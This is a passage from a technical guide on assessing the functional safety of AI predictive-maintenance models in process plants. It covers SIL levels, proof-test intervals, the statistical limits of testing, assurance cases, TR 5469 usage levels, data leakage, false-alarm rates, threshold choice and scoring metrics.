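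Two programs can fail together even if they are wired separately. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli consider three programs that run once a second and vote on the answer, each wrong once in a million runs. If the programs fail independently, the system fails about once in 100 million hours. Without that assumption, the probability of failure in any hour could be anything from zero to about 1 in 100. They also cite an experiment by Knight and Leveson, who ran 27 versions of one program on a million inputs and found far more shared errors than would be expected if the versions failed independently.

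Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, explain that some inputs are harder than others, so if one version of a program fails on an input, another version is more likely to fail on it too. This applies directly to machine learning. Two models trained on the same 20 bearing failures will probably both miss a kind of failure absent from those 20, so an owner should not count them as two protections.

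### Safety integrity levels

IEC 61508 expresses the risk reduction still needed as a safety integrity level (SIL). It uses one scale for functions needed no more than once a year, such as automatically shutting off the feed, and another for functions that are needed more often or act continuously.

| SIL | Average probability of failure on demand | Dangerous failures per hour |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01 to below 0.1 | 0.000001 to below 0.00001 |
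| 2 | 0.001 to below 0.01 | 0.0000001 to below 0.000001 |
| 3 | 0.0001 to below 0.001 | 0.00000001 to below 0.0000001 |
| 4 | 0.00001 to below 0.0001 | 0.000000001 to below 0.00000001 |

The missing factor of ten is the minimum for SIL 1, so any function that achieves SIL 1 would be enough for this reactor. IEC 61511, the version of the standard for process plants, also lets an owner claim a factor of up to ten for an independent protection in the ordinary control system. An AI warning with its own sensor and someone free to respond to it could in principle qualify.

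The probability is only part of a SIL. The standard also controls how engineers specify, write and check the function, because hardware and software fail differently. A relay wears out at a rate that its maker can measure. The standard calls a design mistake a systematic failure, meaning that it has a definite cause and can be removed only by changing the design or process. Errors in a trained model are also systematic failures, so a fixed model that misreads one vibration pattern will usually misread it every time, on every pump. An assessor therefore can't judge the model from a supplier's failure rate for the computer that runs it.

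### When maintenance AI becomes safety-related

A maintenance model can affect safety without ever sending a command, most directly by changing how often someone tests a protective device. A shut-off valve that has stuck open looks normal until a test or an emergency. Engineers estimate its average probability of failure on demand as

dangerous undetected failure rate × test interval ÷ 2.

The formula divides by two because a fault that appears at a random moment between two tests stays hidden for half the interval on average. It is an approximation for a single device, and it assumes that each test finds every fault and that fitters repair faults immediately.

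Suppose the valve develops dangerous undetected faults at a rate of 2 per million hours. With a test every year, or 8,760 hours, the average is

0.000002 × 8,760 ÷ 2 = 0.0088,

which is inside the SIL 2 band. A maintenance model then studies the valve's clean record and recommends a test every two years. The average rises to 0.0175, and the valve drops out of SIL 2. Nobody has touched the valve or its logic. The longest interval that keeps it in the band is just under 10,000 hours, or nearly 14 months.

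The reactor in the overpressure case would still meet its target, because it needs only SIL 1. A plant that needed SIL 2 under its hazard analysis would fall short, and the shortfall might go unnoticed because the maintenance office can change a test date without asking the safety engineers. The owner should require the safety engineers' approval for any AI recommendation that changes the testing of a protective device.

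The supplier may reasonably answer that the model also monitors the valve between tests. If monitoring finds half of the dangerous faults, and fitters repair them promptly, the undetected rate falls to 1 per million hours and the two-year average returns to 0.0088. Finding 43 per cent would be just enough. But the plant then relies on the model's detection rate for its SIL, so the model needs the same evidence as any other diagnostic in a safety system.

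The pump forecast can become safety-related in two further ways. First, the owner may claim that it will prevent nine pump failures in ten. That would cut the initiating events from 0.1 to 0.01 a year, and the worksheet would no longer show a missing factor of ten. The claim may be true, but this pump fails too rarely, about once every ten years, to provide the proof. Second, the owner may cancel the fixed bearing replacements because the forecast seems to make them unnecessary. If the pump then fails twice as often, the accident rate also doubles, to 0.0002 a year. While the replacements and inspections continue, a missed failure leaves the plant roughly where it was before the model was bought, but once they stop, the plant relies on the model in their place.

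### What the generator example leaves out

CISA and its partners list premature replacement as the only risk in their generator example. The example shows how a careful team can choose sensible requirements and still omit the dangerous error.

The stakeholders are the operations team, the maintenance staff and the equipment owners, with no safety engineer among them. The safety and security requirements cover data protection, an 80 per cent limit on network bandwidth, and false alarms, which should be rare and give enough context to act on. The requirement for reliable detection has no numerical target. A developer with a firm instruction about false alarms and a vague one about detection will tend to raise the alarm threshold, so the system will miss more failures.

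The success measures would not reveal that a model misses half of the failures. Suppose a site has eight generator failures a year, each stopping a machine for 50 hours, for a total of 400 hours. If the model catches four of them and a planned repair takes 25 hours, downtime falls to (4 × 50) + (4 × 25) = 300 hours, which exactly meets the target of a 25 per cent reduction.

Whether that matters depends on the generator. If it sells surplus power, a missed failure costs money. If it supplies emergency power to the reactor's cooling pumps, the failure may become apparent during a power cut, when the plant needs it most. Elsewhere in the guidance the agencies do warn that operators who depend on AI may miss critical safety information if the AI misses it. An owner who uses the example as a template should carry that warning into it by adding:

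- the physical consequence of a missed failure, including injury from the machine itself and the loss of whatever it powers
- the protections that work without the model, such as an automatic trip on high vibration
- the largest share of failures that the model may miss, with the evidence for that figure
- the inspections that will continue, and who may cancel them.

### What testing can prove

Suppose a system runs for n hours without a dangerous failure. If its true failure rate is constant at λ, the probability of seeing no failures is e^(−λn). The highest rate that is still reasonably compatible with a clean record is the one that would produce it 5 per cent of the time. Setting e^(−λn) = 0.05 gives

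λ = 3.0 ÷ n.

If a system runs for n hours without failure, the 95 per cent upper bound on its failure rate is about 3 ÷ n per hour, which statisticians call the rule of three. To show a rate below one per million hours, an owner therefore needs 3 million hours without failure. That would take 342 years with one machine running continuously, or 17 years with 20 identical machines. A single failure raises the bound to about 4.7 ÷ n. The hours count only if the system and its working conditions stay the same, so a supplier that retrains the model every month has to start the count again each time.

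The same rule works for demands. About 30 demands without a failure support a claim that the system fails on fewer than 1 in 10 demands, which is the upper limit of SIL 1. SIL 2 takes about 300 and SIL 3 about 3,000. An owner could arrange 30 tests of a pressure trip fairly easily, but they must resemble the range of real emergencies. If a program always gives the same answer to the same input, running one simulated pressure rise through it 30 times counts as only one test.

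NASA researchers Butler and Finelli apply this reasoning to aircraft, where the requirement may be a failure probability of one in a billion for a ten-hour flight. Testing one copy would take more than a million years on average to produce the first failure, and testing 10,000 copies at once would still take 114 years. Testing would also take too long if engineers fixed bugs as they found them. For one program the researchers examined, a standard model of improvement predicted that the last bug they needed to remove would take 340,000 years to appear.

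Butler and Finelli allow one exception, but the number of recorded breakdowns limits its use in predictive maintenance. A system that receives one input a day and processes it in a tenth of a second could in theory reach even the aircraft target with 1.3 years of accelerated testing. A pump forecast runs about once a day, and a computer can replay ten years of records in minutes. But Butler and Finelli point out that somebody has to know the right answer for each input. In predictive maintenance, the useful answers come from real breakdowns, and replaying the same two bearing failures a thousand times adds no evidence about other failures.

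Littlewood and Strigini ask what an observer should believe after a clean test. For someone who starts with no knowledge of the system, they derive the probability of running for a further t hours after t₀ hours without failure:

t₀ ÷ (t₀ + t).

After 1,000 hours without failure, a system has an even chance of running another 1,000 without failure, but only about a 10 per cent chance of running another year. An observer who already has good reasons to trust the system can be more confident, but most of that confidence comes from the earlier reasons. If the goal is an even chance of surviving a million hours and the test lasts 1,000, the observer essentially has to believe before the test begins that the system meets that goal.

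Confidence in a system often comes from its supplier's track record. Littlewood and Strigini treat each past project as a trial. After n successes in n projects, an observer who began with no opinion should expect the next to succeed with probability (n + 1) ÷ (n + 2). After ten successful sites, that probability is 11 ÷ 12, so the eleventh has a 1 in 12 chance of falling short. This is encouraging for a purchase but weak support for a safety claim, and it assumes that the eleventh site is like the other ten.

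### Replies to the argument about testing

In *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability*, Ashmore (2014) argues that software reliability can be measured in at least one meaningful case, although measuring it will not always be practical, and that an owner needs the number to show that risks are ALARP. He is concerned that standards will not require a measurement that only some projects can make, so an owner who only follows a standard may miss a chance to reduce risk. *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* explains that one part of IEC 61508 recommends statistical testing most strongly at SIL 4, even though another part acknowledges how hard it is to demonstrate very high reliability that way.

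The disagreement is smaller for a process plant than for an aircraft, because the impossible test times apply to requirements near one failure in a billion hours. Testing can show that a protection works nine times in ten, and it may be able to show that one works 99 times in 100. It usually can't support claims at SIL 3 or above, or claims about AI that acts continuously.

The most useful reply is to change the plant's design so that it relies less on the software. Bishop accepts in *Does Software have to be Ultra Reliable in Safety Critical Systems?* that testing cannot bound the failure rate tightly enough for systems like avionics. A reactor's owner can often avoid the problem. In the overpressure case, no single layer has to achieve 1 in 100,000, and the relief valve, which contains no software, reduces the risk by a factor of 100 on its own.

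A more refined version of this argument pairs a complex program with one so simple that it may contain no dangerous fault. Suppose the complex program fails on 1 demand in 100, and reviewers judge that there is 1 chance in 100 that the simple one contains any dangerous fault. The chance that both fail is then at most about 1 in 10,000. This multiplication is easier to defend than the one for two ordinary programs, because whether the simple program contains a fault does not depend on how difficult the input is. Reviewers can make such a judgement about a few lines of logic that compare a pressure with a limit, but not about a neural network. The same reasoning supports a run-time guard on an AI controller.

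Prior evidence is the other way to close the gap. A supplier may report millions of operating hours from other sites. Before accepting the figure, the assessor should ask whether the hours come from the same version, whether the machines and loads were similar, and whether anyone would have noticed and recorded a failure. The third question matters most for maintenance models, since a fitter who replaces a seized bearing may never check what the model forecast. Littlewood and Strigini conclude that combining tests, operating record and design evidence raises confidence, but not dramatically.

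The workshop talk *Undependable dependability claims, and the regulators' plight* (Strigini, 2025) starts from the premise that expensive analyses supporting very low accident rates are often wrong, even when their writers are honest. A figure such as 0.000005 a year is therefore best used to compare designs and find gaps, and assessors should distrust it as a forecast.

### Assurance cases

An assurance case collects the reasoning in one place so that others can challenge it. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes a safety case, which is an assurance case for safety, as a documented, structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe in a given context. A safety case contains claims, evidence and arguments. A claim is a statement that is true or false, evidence is an artefact that establishes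 facts, and an argument explains why the evidence supports the claim.

For the pump forecast, the top claim might be: "Using the forecast to plan bearing repairs does not raise the rate of vessel rupture above 1 in 100,000 a year." The owner could divide it as follows:

| Smaller claim | Evidence | What would defeat it |
|---|---|---|
| The protections work without the model | Wiring diagrams; a test with the model switched off | A shared sensor or power supply |
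| A missed failure leaves the plant no worse off than before | The schedule of inspections that continue | Someone cancels an inspection |
| False alarms do not overload the operator | Alarm counts from a trial period | A rise in alarms after a change of season |
| The model in use is the model that the owner tested | Version records | An update by the supplier |

The last column is the most valuable. The plant can use it to see when the case has expired, which a certificate does not show. The column also shows how little of this case depends on the forecast's accuracy. More of the case would depend on accuracy if the owner wanted to cancel the inspections, because the second claim would then fail and a demanding claim about missed failures would have to replace it.

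Lee and colleagues argue that traditional safety cases fit modern AI badly. Engineers who write such cases assume that the system was designed to a specification, that they know how it can fail, and that it will not change unless they change it. With generative AI, developers discover some abilities only after training, and an outside supplier may change the model without notice. Most of this criticism applies to the LLM-based assistants that some vendors now sell to maintenance offices. A fixed model that reads six sensors on one pump is much closer to traditional engineering, and its owner can write an ordinary safety case for it. Outside updates are a risk for both kinds of system, and a contract can address it. CISA and its partners advise owners to have vendors disclose any sign that the AI can give improper advice, and to keep control over when AI features are enabled.

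### The classes and usage levels of TR 5469

An assessor can use the scheme in TR 5469 to decide how far existing safety standards cover an AI system. The scheme is based on how the plant uses the AI and whether engineers know how to show that this kind of AI is safe. The full text of TR 5469 is available as the Bureau of Indian Standards' *Artificial Intelligence* (2024), an identical national edition.

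The usage levels run from A to D. The examples here apply them to the reactor:

| Usage level | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| A1 | Part of a safety-related system, and can make decisions automatically | AI decides when to shut off the feed |
| A2 | Part of a safety-related system, but cannot make decisions automatically | AI looks for faults in the shut-off valve |
| B1 | Used only in development, where the resulting function can decide automatically | AI generates the shut-off logic |
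| B2 | Used only in development, where the resulting function cannot decide automatically | AI helps to develop a diagnostic display |
| C | Outside the safety function, but able to affect it indirectly | AI changes how often the reactor needs its protection |
| D | Outside the safety function, and unable to affect it because of segregation and control | AI orders office supplies |

A pump forecast usually belongs at level C, although owners are likely to place it at level D because it runs on a separate network. TR 5469 gives as an example of level C any technique that raises or lowers the demand rate on a safety system. A forecast does this whenever planners act on it or wrongly ignore a bearing, and a firewall cannot prevent it because the influence passes through the maintenance schedule. AI that adjusts the reactor's set points is also at least level C.

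AI technology falls into three classes. Class I covers AI that engineers can develop and review under existing safety standards, such as a simple formula whose parameters they chose by hand. Class II covers AI for which the existing standards are not enough, but engineers can identify extra methods that fill the gap. Class III covers AI for which engineers cannot identify such methods. One product may span several classes. For example, the software library that runs a neural network can be Class I, while the trained network itself is more likely to be Class II or III.

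The scheme has no accepted route for Class III at any level from A1 to C. At those levels, it also assumes that the model learns only during development. A forecasting model that keeps retraining on live data therefore fits the scheme only at level D, where it cannot affect safety. Many commercial products advertise such continuous learning, so the assessor should ask the supplier to freeze the model between approved updates.

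ISO/IEC presents the scheme only as an example, and the boundary between Classes II and III depends on whether reviewers find the extra methods convincing. Two competent assessors could therefore place the same network in different classes, and only a Class II network can proceed. The Bureau of Indian Standards' edition notes that mature functional safety standards do not cover AI and that some forbid it.

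### The status of TS 22440

TR 5469 is a technical report, so it describes methods without imposing requirements. ISO and IEC are writing a technical specification on the same subject, ISO/IEC TS 22440, which will include requirements. The *Artificial intelligence* entry from DIN, the German standards body, describes Part 1 as requirements for use alongside the existing functional safety standards. According to the *New Work Item Proposal* from BSI, the British standards body, Part 2 will give guidance and Part 3 will give examples. The specification covers AI inside a safety function, conventional protection around a system that uses AI, which most plants should prefer, and the use of AI to design safety functions. BSI adds that the text will include general considerations on how security threats can affect safety.

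Work on TS 22440, ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence*, has been slow. Part 1 entered the work programme in May 2024. The Serbian standards institute's catalogue records that voting on a committee draft of Part 3 closed on 11 April 2026. A committee draft is an early version that national bodies can still change substantially, and none of these listings records a published part. A supplier that claims to comply with TS 22440 should therefore say which part and which draft it means. Until the parts are final, an owner can use TR 5469 to organise the evidence, but the contract requirements will have to come from IEC 61508, IEC 61511 and the plant's own hazard analysis.

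## Testing a model that predicts machine failure

To find out whether a predictor misses more failures than the hazard analysis allows, the owner has to test it on machines and dates that the developers did not use. The owner should write the test plan before seeing any results, because almost any model looks good under some definition of success. The plan should define a failure and a useful warning, and specify how to split the data, which measures to use and where to set the alarm threshold. It should also describe the last stage, a trial in which the model runs beside current practice while the maintenance planners cannot see its forecasts.

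### What counts as a failure

Suppliers use "failure" for different events. *Enhancing failure prediction in nuclear industry* (Mahamadou Saley, Moyaux and colleagues, 2025) defines a fault as an unauthorised deviation from the desired condition, a blocking fault as one that stops operation, and a failure as the permanent loss of a required function. On the reactor's cooling pump, high vibration would be a fault, an automatic stop a blocking fault, and a seized bearing a failure. A model that predicts high vibration well may still be poor at predicting seizure.

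Some labels do not record breakdowns. Alghtus, Gannan and colleagues (2025), in *Short-Horizon Predictive Maintenance of Industrial Pumps Using Time-Series Features and Machine Learning*, tested forecasts on one pump at a petrochemical company in Qatar. Their "early warning" label means that a sensor reads above the 95th percentile of its own history but below the engineering limit. By definition, about 5 per cent of a sensor's readings exceed its 95th percentile, even on a healthy pump. With five sensors that peak at different times, about 25 per cent of moments would get the label, and in one test 39 of 158 did. The best model caught 27 of those 39 five minutes ahead and wrongly flagged 18 of the 119 normal cases. These figures measure how well the model forecasts unusually high readings, not breakdowns.

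Poland, Ravi and Helian (2026), in *Long-Horizon Transformer—Quantile Fault Prediction for Multi-Site Industrial Predictive Maintenance*, used a stricter definition of failure for 72 similar machines in nine factories. They counted a failure only if at least two of three records supported it: the operator's log, the PLC's fault codes and the maintenance record. Experts reviewed the ambiguous cases. The researchers also discarded any data window with a sensor gap of more than five minutes. This keeps the data clean, but a failing machine may also lose its sensors, so an owner who copies the rule should count how many failures it removes.

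How early a warning must come depends on what staff have to do in response. If a bearing takes ten days to arrive and the fitters need up to four more days to schedule the job, a warning is useful only if it comes at least 14 days before the failure.

Published scores rarely show directly how many failures a model predicted in time. Poland and colleagues count a 30-day forecast of failure as correct if a failure follows at any time in the window, so an alarm one hour ahead scores the same as one 29 days ahead. They also make a new forecast every hour, so one failure can produce up to 720 forecasts that should be positive. Their recall, the share of those forecasts that the model got right, was 80 per cent. This could mean that the model recognised every failure 80 per cent of the time, or that it missed one failure in five completely. An owner should ask how many separate failures the model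 predicted at least 14 days ahead.

### Splitting the data by machine and date

Data leakage occurs when a test contains clues to the answer that the model will not have in use. In tests on bearings, this usually happens because recordings of the same bearing appear in both the training data and the test data. The model can then predict the correct label by identifying the bearing, without learning to detect the fault.

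Vieira, Bauler and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a more realistic evaluation of machine learning models*, measured the effect on vibration recordings from Case Western Reserve University, the most widely used data in this field. They trained a neural network on three recordings, each of a different fault type, and then changed only the test data. One test used the same bearings under different loads, and the other used bearings that were not in the training data. They scored the network by the area under the ROC curve, which is the chance that it ranks a recording with a given fault above one without it, and is 50 per cent for random guessing.

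| Test data | Area under the ROC curve |
|---|---|
| Unseen bearings | 63 to 64% |
| Same bearings, different load | 99.8 to 100% |
| Later part of the same recordings | 100% |

Each test used the same trained network, so the gap cannot come from a difference in training data. The gap was smaller on a more diverse dataset from the University of Ottawa, where testing on familiar bearings added only 3 to 6 percentage points.

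Most published results come from the easier kind of test. Vieira and colleagues cite an earlier review in which 40 of 41 studies of the Case Western data had designs open to this bias. They then checked 18 papers from 2025. Eight split the data at random, nine split it by operating condition, such as load, and one did not describe its split. All 18 reported scores above 94 per cent. Part of the problem, as *Advancing machine fault diagnosis* (2025) points out, is that the data set was not created for training and testing machine learning. The team that published a bearing data set from Paderborn University reported 98.3 per cent accuracy even with separate bearings, but Vieira and colleagues could not reproduce that result.

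Leakage can also lead an owner to buy the wrong model. When the training and test data from Case Western came from different bearings, a random forest, which combines many decision trees, scored 85 per cent and the neural network scored 75 per cent. A test with leakage could have hidden this difference by giving both models scores close to 100 per cent.

Fitters replace bearings, so the model will have to work on bearings that were not in its training data, even if the plant uses it on the same pumps that supplied that data. Where nobody has recorded which bearing was fitted when, Vieira and colleagues suggest keeping all data from one sensor on the same side of the training-test split, or better, all data from one machine.

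The data should also be split by date, with the training data earlier than the test data. If a developer tests on one group of pumps from July, the training data from other pumps should stop at the end of May, because the label for 15 June depends on whether the pump failed before 15 July. Any averages used to scale the sensor readings should come from the training data alone. Poland and colleagues kept machines separate, with 43 for training, 14 for tuning and 15 for testing, but all three groups cover the same two years and the same nine factories. Their result therefore applies to a new machine at a familiar site, not to a new site or a later year.

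### Why most alarms can be false

In a fleet of 2,000 pumps, 20 will fail within 30 days. A model catches 90 per cent of the failures and wrongly flags 5 per cent of the other pumps.

| | Fails within 30 days | Does not fail | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alarm | 18 | 99 | 117 |
| No alarm | 2 | 1,881 | 1,883 |
| Total | 20 | 1,980 | 2,000 |

Only 18 of the 117 alarms are correct. This share, 15 per cent, is the model's precision. It is low because healthy pumps outnumber failing ones by 99 to 1, so even a small error rate among the healthy pumps produces many false alarms.

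Accuracy, the share of all predictions that are correct, is almost useless here. The model classifies 1,899 pumps correctly, or 95 per cent. A program that never raised an alarm would classify 1,980 correctly, or 99 per cent, but would miss every failure. An owner should ask for the four counts in the table, which are enough to calculate the other measures.

Even a 5 per cent false-alarm rate is optimistic for an unfamiliar machine. When Vieira and colleagues set their random forest to catch 90 per cent of faults in the Case Western data, it wrongly flagged between 27 and 42 per cent of the other recordings, depending on the fault type. At 27 per cent, the fleet would get 535 false alarms a month.

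Precision measured at one site does not apply to another where failures are rarer. Poland and colleagues report 82 per cent precision, but about 27 per cent of their test windows contained a failure. These figures and their recall imply a false-alarm rate of about 7 per cent. With the same recall and false-alarm rate, the pump fleet would get 16 correct alarms and 139 false ones, a precision of 10 per cent.

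That conversion is rough. Recall and precision at those levels should also give an accuracy of about 90 per cent, yet Poland and colleagues report 82. This may be because they averaged each measure over separate evaluation units, but a buyer would need the counts to confirm it.

### Choosing the alarm threshold

Most models produce a probability of failure, and the owner chooses the level that triggers an inspection. Suppose an inspection costs 2,000 and, if the pump is about to fail, avoids a loss of 100,000. With a failure probability of p, inspecting pays when

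p × 100,000 > 2,000, so p > 0.02.

The owner should therefore inspect any pump with a failure probability above 2 per cent. This threshold applies only if inspectors find every developing failure. If they find only 80 per cent, it rises to 2,000 ÷ 80,000, or 2.5 per cent.

By this standard, the 99 false alarms are no reason to reject the model. Inspecting 117 pumps costs 234,000 and the two missed failures cost 200,000, for a total of 434,000 a month. Waiting for all 20 pumps to fail would cost 2 million, and inspecting the whole fleet would cost 4 million.

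The threshold applies to each additional pump, not to the average alarm. Lowering it might raise the number of failures caught to 19 and the number of false alarms to 297. The owner would then pay 398,000 for 199 more inspections to prevent one more loss of 100,000. Each extra inspection would have about a 0.5 per cent chance of finding a failing pump, well below the 2 per cent needed to cover its cost.

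The rule also needs probabilities that match reality, so that about 2 in every 100 pumps rated at 2 per cent do fail. Many developers upset this match on purpose. Because failures are rare, Alghtus and colleagues added synthetic examples of the rarer labels to their training data, and Poland and colleagues gave failures extra weight. A model trained on equal numbers of failing and healthy pumps behaves as if half the fleet were about to fail. If the true share is 1 per cent, the correction is

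true odds = model's odds × (1 ÷ 99),

where odds are p ÷ (1 − p). A score of 67 per cent then corresponds to a real probability of 2 per cent. An owner who set the threshold at a score of 2 per cent would end up inspecting almost every pump.

Cost alone cannot set the threshold if a failure may injure someone. If the pumps carry hot liquid that can scald a person nearby, the formula would need a price for a burn, and a low enough price would justify any number of missed failures. The owner would also save money while someone else bore the injury. The hazard analysis should therefore set the largest share of failures that the model may miss, and cost should decide only among the thresholds that meet this limit.

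If the limit is 1 missed failure in 20, the cheaper threshold exceeds it by missing 2. The lower threshold just meets the limit but costs 298,000 more a month. Showing that the model misses fewer than 1 in 20 would be harder, because by the rule of three it would have to catch about 60 failures in a row. A splash guard may well cost less, and it would still work if the model missed a failure.

### Scoring forecasts of remaining life

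A model that forecasts remaining useful life needs a different measure, because its answer is a number of days or cycles. The usual one is the root mean square error, which treats early and late forecasts alike. Many researchers add a score that Saxena and colleagues proposed in 2008 for a prognostics challenge on NASA's simulated turbofan engines. As *Learning representations with end-to-end models for improved remaining useful life prognostics* (2021) sets it out, d is the predicted life minus the true life, and each forecast scores

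e^(−d/13) − 1 if d is below zero (early),

e^(d/10) − 1 if d is zero or more (late).

The total score is the sum of the scores for all forecasts, and lower is better. A forecast 20 cycles late scores e² − 1 = 6.4, and one 20 cycles early scores e^1.54 − 1 = 3.7.

The signs in the formula are easy to reverse. *Calibrating Prediction Timeliness Through Multi-Objective Hyperparameter Optimization for Remaining Useful Life Prediction* (2026) prints the same formula but describes negative values of d as late. An assessor can check a supplier's code by entering a forecast that is 20 cycles late and confirming that the result is 6.4.

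The usual justification for the uneven penalty is safety. *Predictive Maintenance* (2026), a study of combat aircraft engines, contrasts a late forecast, which could lead to an in-flight failure, with an early one, which wastes part of an engine's life. That supports a heavier penalty for lateness but not the particular numbers. For an error of 20 cycles, the penalty for a late forecast is 1.7 times the penalty for an early one. The ratio rises from 1.4 at 5 cycles to 10 at 100 cycles only because the two exponentials grow at different speeds. The harm from an engine failure is very unlikely to follow the same curve.

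A 2012 prognostics challenge set different penalties. Its scoring rule, which *SARNet* (2025) uses, halves the credit for a forecast that is 5 per cent late or 20 per cent early. These studies give no cost data to support either rule. *CruiseBench* (2026), a newer turbofan benchmark, keeps the 2008 score so that its results can be compared with earlier work. That is a fair reason for researchers to use the score, but it does not justify using it in a plant.

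The 2008 score can also let one bad forecast determine how models rank. A single forecast 100 cycles late scores about 22,000, as much as 3,400 forecasts each 20 cycles late. *Bayesian Deep Learning for Remaining Useful Life Estimation* (2024) therefore recommends reporting ordinary error measures alongside the score. The total also grows with the number of forecasts, so results may not be comparable between researchers who score one forecast per engine and those who score every cycle.

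An owner can do better by scoring the decision that follows from the forecast. If the planner always repairs a pump 14 days before its predicted failure, a forecast 10 days late does no harm, because the repair still comes in time. If the forecast is 15 days late, the pump fails before the repair and the owner loses the whole pump. An early forecast wastes the remaining days of bearing life. The owner can take the costs of these errors from the plant's own accounts. A safety engineer will also find a count of repairs that would have come too late more useful than a sum of exponentials.

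### Generous scoring of anomaly detectors

An anomaly detector flags readings that look abnormal now, but does not forecast when a machine will fail. Researchers usually grade it with the F1 score, which combines precision P and recall R as 2PR ÷ (P + R). For years, many first applied point adjustment, which credits a detector with catching a whole abnormal period if it flags any moment in it. *Unsupervised Anomaly Detection in Time-series* (2022) explains that the rule is used because one alert may be enough for a person to react. In the paper's example, the adjustment raises the F1 score of the same predictions from 0.32 to 0.85.

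Random alarms can score well under a rule that credits a program with a whole abnormal period if it flags any hour of it. If the period lasts 100 hours and the program flags 5 per cent of all hours at random, the chance that it flags at least one of them is 1 − 0.95^100, or 99.4 per cent. Lyu (2026), in *Did We Actually Fix It?*, reproduced an earlier finding that random scores can reach an F1 of 0.89 in this way. A flag in the last hour also earns full credit, although by then it may be too late to act. *Navigating the Metric Maze* (2023) describes a stricter version that gives credit only if the flag comes within a set time of the period's start.

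Lyu also tested the measures that have replaced point adjustment. He compared random detectors with six real ones on 250 series and counted how often the random ones reached 90 per cent of the best real score. In a single run, the random detectors did not often reach that level on any replacement measure. They reached it more often when he kept only the best of many random attempts, as a developer does when training a model 41 times and reporting the best run.

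| Measure | Random detector looks competitive, one run | Best of 41 runs |
|---|---|---|
| Affiliation F1, which rewards flags close in time to an anomaly | 11% of series | 98% |
| Area under the ROC curve | 4% | 60% |
| Area under the precision-recall curve | 2% | 8% |

The precision-recall measure remains reliable because random alarms cannot have much higher precision than the share of time that is abnormal, which was typically 0.34 per cent in these series. An owner should ask the supplier how many versions of the model it trained and tested, and should have the chosen version tested once on data the supplier has never seen.

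### Failures that repairs prevent

Once staff act on a forecast of failure, they can no longer observe whether it was correct. If a fitter replaces a bearing on day 60, nobody will learn whether it would have failed on day 70 or lasted another year. Lenders have the same problem, because they don't learn whether the applicants they refuse would have repaid.

This can badly distort the pump fleet's record. Suppose planners replace the bearing after each of the 117 alarms, and none of those pumps fails. The failure log then contains only the two failures that the model missed, so the model scores 0 out of 2 against it. If the supplier instead counts every replacement as a failure prevented, the model scores 117 out of 119, or 98 per cent. Neither method gives the true figure, which is 90 per cent.

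Inspecting the removed parts helps show whether the alarms were right. If a workshop finds deep cracks in 18 bearings and ordinary wear in 99, most of the alarms were probably false. But a cracked bearing might have run for another six months, so the workshop should grade the damage without knowing the forecast and compare it with the damage in bearings that did fail.

When fitters replace a bearing after 60 days, before it fails, statisticians call its lifetime "censored". A survival model can use the fact that the bearing lasted at least 60 days, without an invented failure date. This assumes that, among bearings with similar readings, the fitters' choice of which to replace was unrelated to how soon each would have failed. Experienced fitters break that assumption when they replace a bearing because it sounds wrong in a way no sensor records.

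A more direct method is to leave a random sample of flagged machines running, with extra checks, and record whether they fail. An owner could do this with pumps whose failure is cheap and harmless, but not with the reactor's cooling pump. For dangerous equipment, failures on a test rig can supply some of the missing outcomes.

Testers may also be unable to tell whether a model missed faults in the machines it did not flag. In *Scalable, Technology-Agnostic Diagnosis and Predictive Maintenance for Point Machine using Deep Learning* (2025), Ci, Di Santi and colleagues at Alstom, which makes trains and signalling equipment, tested a detector on the motors that move railway points. On one type of machine in service, the model flagged 178 of 58,407 movements, and experts confirmed all 178 as real anomalies. For another type, the researchers acknowledge that they cannot know whether the model missed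 any anomalies.

Checking a random sample of unflagged movements would help, but the sample would have to be large. If experts checked 200 and found nothing wrong, up to 1.5 per cent of the rest could still be abnormal, which is more than 870 movements. If they checked 3,000 and again found nothing wrong, that limit would fall to about 58.

### Prediction intervals

A forecast that a machine will fail in 30 days is more useful with a range, because a planner who needs 14 days' notice can then check the lower end. Conformal prediction is a common way to produce the range. The developer takes past failures that the model was not trained on, measures how wrong the forecast was for each, and makes the range wide enough to have covered most of those failures.

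With 19 such failures and a target of 90 per cent, the developer sorts the errors and takes the 18th smallest, since (19 + 1) × 0.9 = 18. If that error is 12 days, a forecast of 30 days becomes a range of 18 to 42 days. A 95 per cent range would use the largest of the 19 errors. With fewer than 19 failures, the method cannot give a finite 95 per cent range, and a 99 per cent range requires at least 99 failures, which few plants have for one type of machine.

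The promise is that at least 90 per cent of future ranges will contain the true answer, and it has two important limits.

- The new cases must resemble the old ones. Ci and colleagues calibrated their system with half of their test data. Their labelled data came from one machine of each type on a laboratory bench, so the guarantee does not extend to machines in service.
- The 90 per cent is an average over all cases. In the pump fleet, a system could give the right answer for 99 per cent of pumps and still be wrong about all 20 that are about to fail. The developer should check coverage for the failing machines separately.

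People also misread the percentage. Ci and colleagues correctly explain that it describes many predictions together, not the probability that one prediction is right. They then contradict this by advising maintainers that a 95 per cent confidence in "obstacle" means they can be highly confident in that diagnosis.

Bayesian models also produce a range, but they start from assumptions about the model and the noise in the data. If those assumptions are wrong, the range may be too narrow, so it needs the same check against real failures.

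Intervals around a test score need similar care. Poland and colleagues report an area under the ROC curve of 0.820, with a 95 per cent interval of 0.819 to 0.821. The interval is narrow because they resampled individual forecasts as if they were independent, although successive forecasts share 719 of their 720 hours of data. They say that the interval does not describe variation between machines, and the test included only 15 machines. If scores typically varied by 0.1 from one machine to another, an interval that reflected this variation would be roughly 0.76 to 0.88.

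### Results from working plants

Field results are still scarce, and each of the following covers a single organisation or a narrow range of equipment.

| Study | Equipment in the field test | Reported result | Main limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poland and colleagues | 15 machines held out of 72, in nine factories | 80% recall and 82% precision for a fault within 30 days | Every factory also supplied training data |
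| Ci and colleagues | 45 railway point machines | Experts confirmed all 199 flagged movements | Missed anomalies unknown |
| Mahamadou Saley and colleagues | Nuclear-industry equipment | F1 of 56% at 3 hours; 93% at 24 hours with expert knowledge added | Forecast period and inputs changed together |
| Alghtus and colleagues | One petrochemical pump | 27 of 39 unusual readings caught 5 minutes ahead | The label is not a failure |

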